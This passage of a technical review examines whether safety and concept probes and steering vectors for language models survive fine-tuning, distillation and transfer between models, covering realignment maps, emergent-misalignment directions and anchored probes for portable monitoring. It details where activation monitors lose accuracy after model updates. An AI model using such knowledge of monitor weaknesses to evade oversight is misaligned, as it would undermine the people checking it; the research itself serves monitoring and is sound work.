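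This suggests that the direction has moved, but a retrained probe could also be relying on a new confound. Repairing the old probe without using labels gives better evidence, because the repair can only recover what that probe was already detecting.

### Realignment without labels

Duan's repair needs the old model, the new model and a set of unlabelled prompts.

1. Run the same prompts through both models and store each pair of activations, $h_i$ from the old model and $h_i'$ from the new one, at the probe's layer.
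2. Fit a matrix $A$ that turns new activations into old ones, for instance by minimising $\sum_i \lVert A h_i' - h_i \rVert^2$.
3. On later prompts, run only the new model and apply the old probe to $Ah'$.

Since $w \cdot (Ah') = (A^{\top}w) \cdot h'$, the third step is equivalent to replacing the old direction $w$ with $A^{\top}w$, and the same $A$ works for every probe at that layer. Suppose the old direction is $(1, 0)$ and fine-tuning has rotated every activation by 60 degrees. The fitted $A$ rotates them back, and $A^{\top}w$ is $(0.5, 0.87)$, the concept's direction in the fine-tuned model.

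Duan tried realignment on 216 cases. In 105 the probe had not degraded enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. This test was lenient, but the actual scores were much better than it required. With the best map, scores returned to 0.853–0.861 for the personal-data probes (0.855 before the update) and 0.954–0.958 for the harmfulness probes (0.951 before). Random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the scores much worse.

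Duan also reports that no case needed its scores recalibrated, but Duan measured performance by AUROC, which recalibration can't change. The cutoff may still be wrong after realignment, as it was in Shire and Kim's tests.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found similar drift in models still in training. Probe accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a map fitted without labels restored it in all nine cases. Rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift, and the rest required a map that also stretches or skews the space. A different approach avoids fitting a map by describing each input by its similarity to a fixed list of anchor examples.

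### Which probes to check first

Duan trained models to predict the drop in AUROC from facts available before testing the updated model. These included the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and how far apart the two classes were relative to their spread. The baselines were lookup tables of average drops, grouped, for example, by update and monitor.

| Left out of training | Rank correlation with the true drop, best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
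|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One kind of probe | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

The best learned predictor was chosen from more configurations, which slightly favours the learned predictors. In a separate comparison of inputs, using only basic facts about the model, probe, update and layer gave a correlation of 0.669, and adding all the other inputs raised it to 0.703. So an operator can get most of the benefit by hand, by checking fine-tuned models before quantized ones and fragile probes before sturdy ones.

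### A larger update that does less harm

Small adapters break many probes, but heavier training mostly doesn't break more, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). The study trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, then applied them to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a distilled model fine-tuned on 800,000 samples curated with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

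On XSTest, the AUROC started at 0.878–0.931 and changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On requests from other benchmarks, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. Yet the difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

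If each class had the same spread in every direction and rotation were the only problem, a frozen probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of a refitted probe's separation, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two probes. For the distilled models, that fraction is 82–86%. The frozen probes kept 88–98%, as one would expect if part of the rotation was in dimensions where the prompts barely vary.

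The choice of probes may explain why these results look so much better than Duan's. Duan's most robust probe also came from XSTest, so the two studies agree where they overlap most. Tsatsos also averaged activations over the last eight tokens of raw text, whereas Duan used only the token just before a chat model's reply. Fine-tuning may change the activations at that token more. Running both setups on the same models would show how much this difference matters.

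AUROC again stayed stable even though the suitable cutoff changed. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but harmful-sounding requests in the base models and 38–68% in the distilled ones.

### Truth carries over better than refusal

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared truth and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and two models separately fine-tuned from it, Meta's Instruct version and one given only supervised fine-tuning. The base model's truth direction classified statements in the fine-tuned models about as well as their own directions did, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points. It also steered their true-or-false answers equally well. The tests used plain factual statements, so the result may not extend to sycophantic lies, which post-training does seem to make models represent less like other falsehoods.

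Refusal went differently. The table shows how often the Instruct model refused after an intervention with each direction.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after erasing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. But the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its contrast between harmful and harmless prompts may capture harm and very little refusal. They also took each direction from the layer and token where it worked best in its own model, which by itself can lower the similarity between directions. The base direction still worked in the other fine-tuned model, where adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%.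 Both kinds of training seem to have built something that the two fine-tuned models share and the base model mostly lacks.

Directions for personality traits transfer from base to fine-tuned models more like directions for truth than like those for refusal. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted difference-in-means vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour from checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors from as early as 0.22% of the way through pre-training could steer the finished chat model, although later vectors generally worked better. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors for the same traits at the end of pre-training. Transfer was less consistent in a second model, Apertus-8B, where evil vectors extracted during most of pre-training had almost no effect on the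 chat version.

### Vectors trained to improve mathematics

Not all steering vectors come from a contrast. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics problems and leaving its weights alone. They then moved the vectors between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics-tuned versions of a model. The normalized gain is

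$$\frac{\text{score with the donor's vectors} - \text{score without vectors}}{\text{score with the model's own vectors} - \text{score without vectors}}$$

| Vectors moved | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From base to Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| From Instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| From base to Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| From Math to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
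| From Instruct to Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| From Math to Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Vectors from a base model helped its Instruct version more than the reverse. The one negative figure, −0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, is a fraction of the gain from that model's own vectors. Those vectors raised its average only from 35.8% to 38.9%, so the figure amounts to a fall of about one percentage point.

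The Llama figure of 0.74 comes from a test in which both models used the same prompt template. When the Instruct model used a chat template, the base model's vectors moved its score from 11.8% to 11.7%, while its own vectors raised it to 26.1%. The fine-tuned weights were the same in both tests, so changing the template was enough to eliminate the transfer.

It is also unclear how much the vectors encode about mathematics. In a related experiment, a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement. Vectors that mostly get a model to start its solution in the right way could transfer between models even if the models share no direction for reasoning.

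### Models made broadly misaligned by narrow training

Researchers can produce emergent misalignment by fine-tuning one base model on any of several unrelated datasets, so they can test whether the resulting models share a misalignment direction. In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that these directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, and that a direction from one fine-tuned model could suppress misalignment in another.

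Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this agreement depends on the format of the training data. The table gives average cosines between misalignment directions from models with the same starting point.

| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
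| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The last row is the most informative because only the format differs. Training on code may produce another kind of misalignment. But if models trained on code also tend to answer in a different style, their misaligned responses would differ from their aligned ones in style too, and the difference in means would include that difference in style. Extracting every direction from one fixed set of responses would help distinguish these explanations.

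Erasing a direction taken from a different fine-tuned model can increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Erasing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but erasing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so the increase probably arises in later layers. Erasing a random direction would show whether the increase depends on the erased direction's link to misalignment.

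Within the advice format, the similarity seems to extend beyond the directions to the attention heads that move activations along them. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. For each model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the activation along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models.

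They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model's heads. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. When they replaced random heads from the same layers instead, the rates were 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. On average, one model's outputs restored 0.59 to 1.19 times the effect of another model's own outputs. The tests used only nine prompts, and all three datasets belong to the group where Li and colleagues also expect agreement.

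A direction extracted before the harmful training can also be useful. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) takes an honesty vector from Llama-3.3-70B and applies it to a version fine-tuned on risky financial data. Fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and two ways of steering with the old vector reduced it to 24.2% and 20.8%. On a separate honesty test, the score had dropped from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%. Successful steering doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the harmful training leaves the honesty direction unrotated, since a vector that is 35 degrees off still has 82% of its length along the right direction.

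## Carrying directions between models with a learned linear map

A fine-tuned model starts with its base model's coordinates, so a direction found in the base model can at least be applied in the fine-tuned one. Two separately trained models don't share a starting point, so to use a direction from one in the other, researchers usually run both on the same texts and fit a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's.

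### Why a vector cannot be copied

A vector from one model often has the wrong number of entries for another. Activations have 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B. The same layer number can also fall at a different relative depth. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and Qwen2.5-3B has 36, so layer 10 is past the middle of the first model and in the first third of the second.

Directions can't be copied directly even between models of equal width, because their coordinates differ. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for six emotions from models that process both text and images. Two of these models, Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, have 4,096 dimensions, but their vectors for the same emotion had an average cosine similarity of about zero.

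### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A simple map could still work if the two models represent their inputs in similar ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different training data and objectives.

If two models have the same width and the dot product between the centred activations for any two texts is the same in both, some rotation or reflection maps one set of activations exactly onto the other. In real models the dot products match only roughly, so most researchers also allow the map to stretch the space.

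Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, give a version of the argument based on features. Let the vector $c$ record how strongly each feature is present in a text. If a source model $S$ and a target model $T$ encode the same features, each with its own vectors, their activations are

$$h_S = P_S\,c + b_S, \qquad h_T = P_T\,c + b_T$$

If a linear function can recover $c$ from $h_S$, applying $P_T$ to the result gives a linear map from one model to the other. Bello and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models with the same tokenizer and training data. Even for such models, the map can only be approximate, because models probably encode more features than they have dimensions, and a small model may lack some of the large one's features.

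### Fitting the map

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Run both models on the same texts and record their activations, for instance at the last token.
2. Pair a layer of the source with a layer of the target, usually at the same relative depth.
3. Find the matrix $A$ and the constant vector $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert A h_{S,i} + b - h_{T,i} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert^2$$

4. Move the direction through $A$ and test it in the other model.

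The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the entries of $A$ small. A map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B has about 8.3 million entries, and without the penalty, infinitely many matrices would fit equally well when there are fewer than 2,304 texts. *PRISM* (2026) also reduces both models' activations to their top principal components before fitting. The penalty and this reduction both favour the dimensions along which activations vary most, so a map can fit well overall and still lose a concept encoded along low-variance dimensions.

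The constant $b$ matters for activations but not for a difference in means, because it appears in both averages and cancels:

$$(A\mu_S^{+} + b) - (A\mu_S^{-} + b) = A(\mu_S^{+} - \mu_S^{-}) = A\theta_S$$

Bello and colleagues nevertheless add the constant to the steering vectors they map. This adds the same component to every mapped vector. For example, if $A\theta_S$ is $(1, 0)$ and $b$ is $(0, 3)$, the result is $(1, 3)$, which has a cosine of only 0.32 with the correct direction.

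Anyone who has the original stimulus set doesn't need a map, because they can run the target model on those stimuli and extract a new direction. A map is useful when the labelled examples are private or expensive to recreate, since fitting it takes only unlabelled text. Duan's method for repairing probes after fine-tuning also needs only unlabelled text.

### Steering vectors and probes follow different rules

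Adding a steering vector $v$ to the source activation changes the mapped activation by

$$A(h_S + v) + b - (A h_S + b) = Av$$

so a steering vector moves forward from source to target through $A$. A probe moves backward, from target to source. As in Duan's realignment, applying the target's probe $w$ to mapped activations amounts to applying $A^{\top}w$ to the source's own activations. The constant $b$ only shifts the cutoff.

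In a two-dimensional example, let $A$ triple the first dimension and leave the second unchanged, with $b = 0$. The source's steering vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(3, 1)$ in the target. Suppose the target's probe also has the weights $(3, 1)$. Applying $A^{\top}$ gives the equivalent probe in the source, $(9, 1)$. Applying $A^{-1}$, which would be right for a steering vector, gives $(1, 1)$, which is 39 degrees away. The two can give scores with opposite signs. The source activation $(1, -2)$ maps to $(3, -2)$, which the target's probe scores at 7. The weights $(9, 1)$ also give 7, but $(1, 1)$ gives −1.

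If $A$ were a rotation, its transpose would be its inverse and both rules would give the same direction. In general, they agree only if $A^{\top}A$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the map preserves angles. The two rules reflect the distinction Yao and colleagues draw between a displacement and a set of weights, which matters most for maps that stretch some dimensions much more than others.

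### When the map has already seen the concept

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) uses least-squares maps to transfer steering vectors for 11 concepts between the chat versions of Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The main experiment fits each map on the same contrasting texts that define the steering vector. The mapped vectors work about as well as the target model's own vectors.

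That result is weak evidence that the models share a concept. With fewer texts than dimensions, least squares can match every target activation exactly. The map then turns the source's average for each class into the target's average, so $A\theta_S$ is the target's own difference in means. With more texts, $A\theta_S$ no longer equals that difference exactly but should stay close to it, because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every linear function of the source activations, and some such function usually predicts the labels well.

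Xing and colleagues measured how misleading it can be to score a map on the same pairs used to fit it. They fitted a rotation to six pairs of emotion vectors and scored it on those six pairs. The average cosine was at least 0.98, but it was still 0.87 when they replaced one model's vectors with random directions. When they fitted the rotation on five emotions and tested it on the sixth, the cosine was close to zero for the random directions and between 0.13 and 0.45 for the real vectors.

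Huang and colleagues' better evidence comes from maps fitted on texts about a different concept. The table averages their results over all six combinations of source and target. The first two rows give the probability of the answer that shows the trait, and the last two give a language model's ratings from 0 to 10.

| Concept | No steering | Target's own vector | Mapped, fitted on the same concept | Mapped, fitted on another concept |
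|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 66.6% | 85.1% | 85.7% | 79.9% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 61.9% | 77.1% | 76.7% | 72.6% |
| Happiness | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

The first two concepts kept about 70% of the mapped vector's effect, while happiness kept 39% and fear kept 12%. Huang and colleagues conclude that different concepts share the same linear transformation, but judging by these figures, the maps seem to capture only part of it. The first two concepts may do better because their texts have the same multiple-choice format as the texts used to fit the replacement map. Differences in vector length may also explain some of the losses.

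The controls are also hard to interpret. Adding Llama2's corrigibility vector to Llama3.1 without a map lowered the probability of the corrigible answer from 81.6% to 48.1%, and vectors passed through random matrices also gave results near 50% for most traits. A vector with no effect would have left the probability at 81.6%, so a result near 50% suggests that the model can no longer tell the answers apart. The random matrices may have caused this by making the vectors too long. The reported difference between learned and random matrices implies that the random entries have a typical size of 1, and such a matrix makes a vector about 60 times as long. Almost any vector of that length would disrupt the model, though the experiment may have rescaled the vectors before adding them.

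### Steering a large model from a small one

Bello and colleagues trained the map on general text rather than on examples of the concept, using ten million tokens for base models. They then used it to move steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. On multiple-choice tasks from Tan and colleagues, they steered the larger model with the mapped vector and with its own vector, and compared the resulting logit differences. For most tasks, the two sets of differences were highly correlated across questions.

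A high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because some questions strongly favour one answer regardless of steering. At a steering strength of zero, the two sets are identical, so their correlation is 1 even for a useless vector, and it will stay high at low strengths. Bello and colleagues also report small differences between the two sets, but the differences would also be small if neither vector had much effect. Relative steerability would be a better measure because it compares how much each vector changes the answers.

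Their second piece of evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They took a published dictionary of 16,384 vectors for each model and fitted a linear map from the 9B model's dictionary to the 2B model's. The square root of the sum of squared errors was about 114, which they call low because random matrices gave a much larger error.

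If each dictionary vector has length 1, as is usual, this error is about what two unrelated dictionaries would give. The whole 2B dictionary would have a size of $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$ by the same measure. A least-squares fit with 3,584 inputs and 16,384 rows explains about 22% of the squared size by chance, which leaves an error of 113. The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger. This result doesn't count against the hypothesis, because the test paired features by position and separately trained dictionaries list their features in different orders.

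Bello and colleagues provide more direct support in a smaller demonstration. They steered the 9B model using the 2B model's features for writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French. Mapping a feature's strength directly to the larger model's activations worked better than mapping from the smaller model's activations, perhaps because the smaller model's activations mix many features together.

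Also in 2025, Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues transferred interventions between language models, mostly with a nonlinear autoencoder. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team trained its map on the same data it used to derive the steering vectors, and got mixed or negative results with linear maps. So a linear map isn't always enough, even when it is trained on the relevant examples.

### A map built from the vocabulary

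Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a linear map between two models without running either on any text. Every language model has an unembedding vector for each token, and the dot product of this vector with the final activation is the token's logit. If two models share a tokenizer, their unembedding vectors can be paired by token. Lee and colleagues used the pairs for 100,000 tokens to fit the map from one model's vectors to the other's.

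They had first checked whether models arrange their token vectors similarly. For 20,000 tokens, they computed the cosine between every pair of token vectors in each model and correlated these cosines across models. The correlations were high within the GPT2 and Llama3 families, except for the input embeddings of Llama3 models that keep separate vectors for input and output. Correlations were low in the Gemma2 family.

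Lee and colleagues moved steering vectors for seven behaviours, including corrigibility and sycophancy, from the 1B and 3B Llama3 models to the 8B model. In most cases, the mapped vectors had effects similar to those of the 8B model's own vectors. In GPT2 models, mapped vectors usually reduced toxic text about as well as the models' own vectors.

This map follows the rule for probes, because an unembedding vector scores activations as a probe does. If $h_T = Ah_S$ and both models give each token the same logit, the source's unembedding vector must be $A^{\top}$ times the target's. The forward map for unembedding vectors is therefore the inverse of $A^{\top}$, while a steering vector needs $A$. In the two-dimensional example, the inverse of $A^{\top}$ would turn the steering vector $(1, 1)$ into $(0.33, 1)$, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the correct result, $(3, 1)$. Using the unembedding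 map for steering vectors does little harm if $A$ nearly preserves angles, and the high correlations within GPT2 and Llama3 suggest that it does in those families. Gemma2 would have been a harder test, but the steering experiments covered only GPT2 and Llama3.

The method may also work partly because steering vectors promote particular words. The tokens closest to the 3B model's vector for preferring immediate rewards included "straightforward" and "simple". The 8B model's vector, after being mapped into the 3B model, was close to "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate". A map fitted on token vectors should carry this part of a steering vector well, but the fitting data include no examples of how the models encode anything that doesn't correspond to a word.

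### Combining many layers

Pairing layers by relative depth assumes that both models compute things in the same order and at the same pace. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, instead learn a map that averages all the source layers for each target layer, with weights that depend on the prompt. The map then converts the average into the target's space with a matrix and a small neural network, both shared by all layers.

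The researchers trained a map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using prompts from a set of 1,030 conversations. For each target layer, the map gave most weight to source layers at a similar relative depth, but it used a band of layers rather than just one. Restricting the map to one source layer per target layer made it clearly worse at matching activations. Maps were generally less accurate for pairs that included Gemma.

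The maps were tested with linear probes trained on one model's activations to predict whether its answers to trivia questions were correct. The probes were then applied to activations mapped from another model into the first model's space. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Map | Models with equally many layers | From more layers to fewer | From fewer layers to more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear regression for each pair of layers | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
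| Shared nonlinear map, layers paired by depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Shared nonlinear map, learned mixture of layers | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

In the last column, the full method has roughly twice the separation of linear regression. Most of its advantage comes from the shared nonlinear map, which adds about 0.05–0.06 to the AUROC, while learning the layers adds between 0.004 and 0.037. This doesn't prove that the relation between the models is nonlinear, because each linear regression had at most 1,030 training prompts, fewer than the number of dimensions in any of the models, and could easily overfit. The shared map learned from every layer at once, so it had many more examples.

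All these scores are modest, and a better map may not raise them much. A perfect map would reproduce the activations of the model with the probe, so the probe would predict whether that model answers correctly. But the operator wants to know whether the other model answers correctly, and the two don't always get the same questions wrong. A probe for a property of the text, such as its topic, wouldn't have this problem.

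With the flexible map, when the layer weights change with the prompt, the source direction that corresponds to the probe changes too. An operator therefore can't store a single vector for the new model and must run the map on every input.

### A concept or a shared component

A good result on a held-out concept doesn't prove that the map carried that concept. Suppose each concept's vector is the sum of a shared component of length 3 and a perpendicular, concept-specific component of length 1. A map that carried the shared component perfectly and lost everything else would still give each mapped vector a cosine of 0.95 with the correct one. The shared component could come from a common answer format, such as the two-option questions used for all seven behaviours that Lee and colleagues transferred.

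Subtracting the average vector across concepts removes the component they share. It also helps to check that each mapped vector promotes its own concept more than the others. Xing and colleagues did both with their six emotions. They fitted rotations on 3,000 images, either neutral faces or everyday pictures from ImageNet, without using the emotion vectors or their labels. They then added the mapped vectors to Qwen3-VL while it classified the emotion in photographs of faces. The table shows the change in log probability for the added emotion and the average change for the other five.

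| Source of the vector | Map | Cosine with Qwen3-VL's own vector | Added emotion | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | None | 1 | +4.96 | −1.43 |
| Ministral-3 | None | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Ministral-3 | Random rotation | 0.02 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Ministral-3 | Fitted on neutral faces | 0.70 | +4.11 | −0.77 |
| Ministral-3 | Fitted on ImageNet | 0.47 | +3.33 | −0.45 |
| InternVL3.5 | None | 0.71 | +4.83 | −1.32 |
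| InternVL3.5 | Fitted on neutral faces | 0.83 | +4.46 | −1.01 |
| InternVL3.5 | Fitted on ImageNet | 0.56 | +3.89 | −0.59 |

The Ministral-3 results are strong evidence that a map can carry a concept. The fitted maps raised the added emotion and lowered the others, which a component common to all six emotions couldn't do. The random rotation kept the vectors' lengths and the angles between them but had almost no effect, so the effect must depend on alignment with Qwen3-VL's coordinates. The maps could still be carrying something broader than a single emotion, such as pleasantness, along with enough detail to tell the six apart.

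For InternVL3.5, mapping weakened steering. Its language component is based on Qwen3, so the two models' vectors were already similar, much like those of a base model and its fine-tuned version. The map fitted on neutral faces raised the cosine from 0.71 to 0.83 but reduced the effect on the added emotion from 4.83 to 4.46. When two models may have a common ancestor, the original vector is worth trying before fitting a map.

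## Comparing models through shared anchor examples

Each fitted map works in only one direction between two models, so connecting seven models to each other takes 42 maps. Another approach gives all the models the same coordinates. Researchers show every model the same fixed list of examples, called anchors, and describe each new input by how similar its activation is to each anchor's. This gives one number per anchor, regardless of the model's width.

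### Relative representations

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, named this description a relative representation. If $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$ and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the anchors, it is

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(h(x), h(a_1)),\; \dots,\; \cos(h(x), h(a_k))\big)$$

Rotating, reflecting or rescaling all of a model's activations leaves these cosines unchanged. In the following example, model B's activations are model A's activations rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in length.

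| Example | Activation in model A | Activation in model B | Cosine with the new input, in either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 0.8 |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | 0.6 |
| Anchor 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−1.6, −1.2) | 0 |
| New input | (0.8, 0.6) | (−1.2, 1.6) | – |

An ordinary probe with weights $(1, 0)$ scores the new input at 0.8 in model A and −1.2 in model B. A probe with weights $(1, 0, 0)$ on the three cosines scores it at 0.8 in both models.

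A probe on the cosines still defines a concept direction in each model. If $w_i$ are its weights and $\hat a_i$ is the activation of anchor $i$ scaled to length 1, then

$$\sum_i w_i \cos(h, a_i) = \frac{1}{\lVert h \rVert}\Big(\sum_i w_i\, \hat a_i\Big) \cdot h$$

The sum in brackets is the direction, built from the model's own anchor activations. For the weights $(1, 0, 0)$, it is $(1, 0)$ in model A and $(0, 1)$ in model B, so the same weights give the right direction in each model's own coordinates.

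This method is exact only if the models differ by no more than a rotation, a reflection and a change of scale. If a third model tripled the first dimension of model A, the new input's cosine with anchor 2 would be 0.24 instead of 0.6. Shifts also change the cosines. Adding $(4, 0)$ to every activation in model B would change the three cosines to 1.00, 0.87 and 0.55. Moschella and colleagues rely on the networks' own normalization to keep activations centred, whereas *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2024) adds a centring step.

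In one of the original tests, Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative product reviews using an English model's relative representations, then applied it unchanged to separate models for other languages, with translated reviews as anchors. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90 in English, 83 in Spanish, 78 in French and 66 in Japanese. The same test on ordinary activations gave 44–54 in the other three languages, about the level of guessing. Parallel sentences from Wikipedia also worked as anchors, though less well in Spanish and French. But *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) points out that the classifier has to be trained on relative representations, so an existing probe for ordinary activations can't be used with this method.

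### Anchored probes for language models

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, published in October 2026, Bakker and Louizos test whether probes on anchor coordinates transfer between language models. They use the angle itself as each coordinate instead of its cosine. They also join the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, this turns 131,072 numbers into 300 or 600 angles. Layers with larger activations have more influence on the angles.

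They trained each probe on one model and applied it unchanged to the others. They used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models for trivia and safety, and four models for mathematics. The trivia probes use the activation just before the model answers to predict which option is correct. The safety probes predict whether Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful text, will label the response unsafe. The mathematics probes use the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the solution will be correct. They used 600 anchors for safety and 300 for each of the other tasks.

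The table gives AUROC. For the last column, Bakker and Louizos chose the source model whose probe did best on the other source models, using no labels from the new model.

| Task and dataset | Ordinary probe trained on the new model | Anchored probe trained on the new model | Transferred, average source | Transferred, chosen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
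| Trivia, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Trivia, SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Safety, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Safety, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Averaged within each task, probes from the chosen source kept 85–91% of the amount by which the anchored probe's AUROC exceeded 0.5. These averages include weaker results, such as 59% on TruthfulQA. The measure also understates the loss. On BeaverTails, the probes kept 81% of the above-chance AUROC but, by the transfer formula, only about two thirds of the separation between the classes. At a false alarm rate of 10%, they caught 63.5% of unsafe responses, down from 82.0%.

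Still, the anchors clearly help. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and depth, so an ordinary probe from one can be applied directly to the other. On the trivia tasks, such probes averaged 0.480, while anchored probes averaged 0.940. Bakker and Louizos also gave an algorithm only the distances between 600 anchors within each of two models, with the anchors' order scrambled. It matched 20.7% of the anchors correctly, against 0.16% by chance, which is good evidence that the models arrange the examples in partly the same way. For pairs of models from different families, the algorithm matched 10.3% on BeaverTails and 5.3% on Toxic-chat.

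Small neural networks transferred much worse than linear probes at first. Rescaling the new model's coordinates using its own anchors raised the networks' AUROC from 0.577 to 0.765 on BeaverTails and from 0.629 to 0.780 on Toxic-chat. A shift in the coordinates can push a neural network's inputs outside the range it was trained on, but doesn't affect a linear probe's AUROC.

### The correct answer or the chosen one

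The TruthfulQA loss comes mostly from one model, Llama-3.2-3B. A probe trained on that model worked well, but the five probes transferred to it averaged 0.464. Llama-3.2-3B also answered the fewest questions correctly (55.8%). Across all 36 combinations of model and trivia dataset, a model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.976 with how well probes transferred to it. Bakker and Louizos suggest that transfer is less reliable for models that do poorly at the task.

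Perhaps the transferred probes mainly detect which option the model is about to choose. Probes trained to predict the chosen option transferred with an AUROC of at least 0.983 from the selected source. The models answered about 96% of the two-option SciQ questions correctly, so a probe for the chosen option would look like a probe for the correct one. On a model that is right 56% of the time, the same probe would do little better than guessing at identifying the correct option. Jayabahu's game has the same ambiguity between truth and compliance.

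The results across model sizes fit this explanation. A probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.682 on that model but 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, whose own probe reached 0.960. This improvement would be odd unless the probe detects the answer the model will give and the larger model's answer is usually right. In the other direction, from 70 billion to 1 billion, the AUROC was 0.505. Testing transferred probes only on questions the new model gets wrong would show which answer they detect. The AUROC would stay above 0.5 if a probe detects the correct answer and fall close to 0 if it detects the answer the model will give.

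### New datasets, updated models and other families

Anchored probes also did well when only the dataset changed. When trained on TruthfulQA and tested on SciQ in the same model, they had an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.749 for ordinary probes. An anchored probe that used a single layer reached 0.853, so combining layers explains little of the gain. Probes with 300 coordinates instead of several thousand may be less likely to overfit to one dataset. Anchored and ordinary probes performed about equally on safety.

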